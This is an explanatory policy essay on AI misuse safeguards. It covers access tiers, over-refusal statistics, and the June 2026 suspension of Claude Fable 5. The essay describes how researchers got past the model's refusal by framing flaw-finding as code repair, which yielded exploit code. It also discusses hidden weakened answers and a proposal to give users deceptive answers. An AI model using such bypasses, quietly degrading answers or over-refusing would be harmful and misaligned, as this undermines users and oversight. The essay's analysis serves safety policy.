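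Individual applicants for the Defense tier need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must also show evidence of their work, such as an industry accreditation or proof that their testers have recognised qualifications. Anthropic reviews each Specialized application with the US government.

The rules leave out some honest people. An independent penetration tester cannot apply for the Red Team tier, however skilled. A small firm without an industry listing or accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. People on Claude's free plan cannot apply at all. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval, and products that let customers prompt the model directly are not yet eligible. Approved users may still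 run into blocks on permitted work.

Similar rules in biology would probably favour scientists at well-known universities over students, independent researchers and people at institutions unfamiliar to a foreign company. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access tiers based on a tool's risk, with criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. Tiers could exclude fewer people, because low-risk tools would need only light checks.

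In Righetti's central estimates, an unguarded AI system adds 0.97 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, and 0.11 of those points come from the 150,000 laboratory biologists with PhDs. If all of them were verified and given full access, and perfect refusals stopped everyone else, these estimates suggest the system would still add about a ninth of the unguarded risk.

But each of those biologists adds about 22 times as much risk as a science graduate does, and credentials are weak evidence of intentions. The researcher behind the anthrax letters of 2001 would have passed any reasonable check.

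Marshall and colleagues list this difficulty of verifying intent among several ways the checks can fail. Users may share their credentials, impostors may fake them, and institutions differ in how closely they supervise their staff. Anthropic's programme limits the number of users in the upper tiers and makes organisations replace access keys at least every seven days, which gives some protection against sharing and theft but none against an approved user who turns to crime.

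Monitoring can help with that. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) takes banking as its model. Banks must identify customers before serving them, and they watch transactions over time for suspicious patterns. Anthropic likewise keeps the data of most people in its cyber programme so that it can look for misuse. But organisations already exempt from data retention keep that exemption when they use the programme for internal work, so Anthropic has less data to search if one of their employees misuses the model.

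### Weaker models and partial answers

A developer can also make each false block less disruptive. Fable 5 does this by switching to a weaker model, so the user still gets a reply. Someone asking about a laboratory method may lose little, and Anthropic can set a wider safety margin than if every block ended the conversation. An attacker usually gains little from the switch, because Opus 4.8, the substitute at launch, itself refused about 95% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts.

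The substitute model also improves over time, and by August it was Opus 5. It is safe for this purpose only while its abilities and safeguards keep the risk low, so the developer has to reassess it with each change. The arrangement doesn't help a scientist who needs an ability that only the strongest model has.

Another compromise is a partial answer, such as the general replies OpenAI trains its models to give to sensitive biology questions. There is little evidence on how useful honest scientists find these replies. BioTIER counts a general answer as a refusal if it leaves out the specific information requested, so a helpful summary scores the same as an outright refusal.

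Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research were a mistake, because a user who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may waste days on it, or blame their own work when it fails. Goldman reports that Anthropic apologised the day after launch and promised to make the limits visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving attackers convincing but wrong answers, which would pose the same risk to any honest user whom a classifier mistook for an attacker.

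### Whether robustness requires over-refusal

Some evidence suggests that stricter models also refuse more harmless requests. OR-Bench, an earlier test of 32 models that Marshall and colleagues cite, found that models that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. In BioTIER, no model that refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts answered 90% or more of the harmless ones. Even Sonnet 4.6, which refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, answered 3.6% of the dangerous ones without any jailbreak, far above the one-in-a-million failure rate that a near-perfect safeguard might need.

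However, developers have strengthened safeguards with little or no increase in wrongly blocked requests. Between its two BioTIER tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of dangerous prompts to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. Google appears to have added a filter outside the model. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers resisted attacks better than the first and wrongly blocked fewer requests, with little extra computing. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio calls the trade-off "real but bounded" and expects a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge to reduce it.

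Gemini improved from a low starting point, where gains are easier. Nobody has shown that a developer can go from 95% to 99.99% without blocking many more honest users, and the bell-curve example suggests that lowering the threshold alone would block an extremely large number of them. Better classifiers can spare most of the public, because they can learn to tell a question about a blood test from a question about weapons. They help much less when a virologist asks exactly what an attacker would ask. For those questions, a developer has to refuse some honest users, answer some attackers, or find out who is asking.

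## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Repairing a program involves much of the same work as looking for its weaknesses, because nobody can repair a flaw without first finding it. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after Amazon reported that its researchers had used this overlap to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic then shut the model off for everyone. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export controls unprecedented.

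### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the planned release several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to a source at Anthropic, they gave it 90 minutes to do so because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain.

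The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had cut off all customers.

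Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because the government had approved its users. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls a fragile truce.

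### What the bypass obtained

Most published detail about the bypass comes from Anthropic. The main outside account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company and believes she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. She writes that the researchers gave several Claude models code containing publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. In several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

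Anthropic adds that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's classifiers are supposed to block exploit writing, so the bypass produced at least one answer of a kind Anthropic meant to withhold. Anthropic still called the bypass minor because weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration.

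Moussouris got the report from Anthropic but said the company was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, which argued that GPT-5.5 and several other models could review code in much the same way. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their signatures are therefore evidence of what security workers already did with other models, but not independent checks of the bypass.

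The security expert Bruce Schneier was less reassuring about the safeguards. In a short post, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026), he noted that somebody had bypassed the restriction within days of release, but he did not assess how much harm the bypass could do. Readers commenting on the post linked the bypass to a well-known jailbreaker rather than to Amazon, and one doubted that ordinary users could repeat it.

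### What the government and Amazon said

Amazon told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone, but that it was unclear why the company had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a wish to hurt a competitor is not an obvious explanation.

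David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on 13 June. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw, Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks also said that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation. He found it hard to understand how the company could then call a jailbreak of it not serious, according to New Kerala (2026).

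Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The order came about a day after Amazon's call, so officials had little time to evaluate this particular bypass. According to Anthropic, CAISI has since tested both the original safeguards, whose failure prompted the order, and their replacement, and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong".

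Officials may have had another reason for haste. Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* notes that it was unclear what evidence they had. Real use by a hostile group would justify more urgency than a laboratory demonstration, but it would still matter whether the group had gained anything it could not get from Kimi K2.7.

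### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company's premise is sound, since AISI found a universal jailbreak, a much more serious failure, in every model released up to October 2025 whose safeguards it tested. Fable 5 was available for about three days before the order and unavailable for 19. A model that repeated that cycle would be online about 14% of the time.

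But the government did not propose to treat every model this way. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. Anthropic's warning therefore overstates the immediate effect. The warning becomes more accurate as other companies' models reach that level, and Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to do so within months.

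One argument for caution is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using its full abilities. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which AISI tests hacking. When someone first finds a bypass, nobody knows whether further work will broaden it. Another argument is that a government can reverse a suspension but not an attack on a power grid.

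The strength of that argument depends on how much a suspension reduces the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending the model costs its users and Anthropic $500 million, and that the feared attack would cause $50 billion of damage. The suspension is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point. A narrow bypass that gives attackers nothing new would hardly change that chance, whereas one that might soon expose all of Mythos 5's abilities could change it by more than a point. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws, but it didn't publish its fuller comparison until 30 June, so officials had to rely on its claim, wait for tests or assume the worst.

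The order also cut off the organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems, although they had nothing to do with the bypass. Attackers could keep using other models, as Moussouris pointed out.

Officials also gave different accounts of what they wanted. According to Sacks, Anthropic only had to fix one jailbreak. But the government had reportedly asked for a model that nobody could jailbreak, which no company can supply. The official who spoke to Axios instead described a review of any model at Mythos's level or above to ensure that the government's security systems were ready for it. Under that rule, even a model with flawless safeguards would need clearance.

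The legal route made the standard harder to identify. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Members of Congress questioned this new use of export controls in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

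### Thirty days of customer data

Anthropic responded to the demand for fewer jailbreaks by saying that it had never relied on refusals alone. It also monitored for successful jailbreaks, and for this reason it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. It said this change carried "real costs" in its dealings with customers.

The order came three days after release, so the retention period covered every conversation since launch. If officials had given Anthropic an account name or an example of the suspected misuse, its staff could have searched for related activity. Such a search lets a company keep the model running, rather than recall it, while it finds out whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

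However, logs are less useful against this bypass, because a criminal who asks a model to repair stolen code leaves a record that looks like an ordinary programmer's. Reviewers would need other clues, such as whose code it was or what the user did next, and a month of conversations may not contain them. Retained data helps most with attackers who return often or ask for things that few honest users want.

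### The repair and its side effects

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure is for the reported technique, not for every way of disguising a search for flaws as something harmless.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, which partly supports Moussouris's prediction that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. In a later post for Luta Security, she argued that models that limit themselves are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. That would be true only if attackers already had equally good tools elsewhere. They had such tools for the flaws in Amazon's report, but Anthropic's tests give no reason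 to think they had them for everything Mythos 5 can do.

Fable 5's other safeguards held up in an independent test after its return. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, compared with 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Based on jailbreaks alone, a government would have had better grounds to suspend those two models than Fable 5, though this comparison leaves out how capable each model was.

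The new classifier may not have been what changed the government's mind. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, listed commitments by Anthropic that included looking for security risks and addressing them proactively, DW reports. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The government let the model return with safeguards that Anthropic said somebody would eventually break.

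### A scale from 0 to 4

The dispute was partly about what "serious" meant, and the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
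| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

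The scores add up to a level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, has no quick fix, or becomes worse when combined with other jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

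*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the lowest and highest jailbreak ratings. A jailbreak that yields only an attack found in common tutorials rates 0, while a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates 4.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the axes combine. A jailbreak that got a model to find that flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have a high capability gain. If it found only that flaw, its breadth would be zero, which would lower the total, but reviewers could raise the level because so much software contained the flaw. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain, so its level would be 0 however easy it was to find and use.

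Amazon's bypass would also rate 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. If Fable 5 had been the only model able to do the work, the rating would be much higher, because the technique took little skill and newspapers had described it. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself. Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the bypass was minor at most, but acknowledged that it knew few specifics.

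A company that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-author complain in AI Frontiers that developers contest the severity of outside findings and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards. A shared scale narrows such arguments but does not determine who does the scoring. Scores are also based on what a jailbreak has been shown to do, while officials may worry more about what it could lead to. The baseline rises as other models improve, so a jailbreak can fall to level 0 simply because rival companies have released something equally dangerous.

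Anthropic promised to start deploying protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the highest severity level. Its draft leaves open which severity level, if any, should lead a government to suspend a model.

Other companies have since taken up the idea, though not Anthropic's exact scale. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of its own framework. It keeps four similar axes, but capability gain caps the final rating, so reviewers have less freedom than under Anthropic's draft to raise the rating of a jailbreak that adds little capability. The Forum advises against relying on the framework while it is still taking comments, according to Tom's Hardware.
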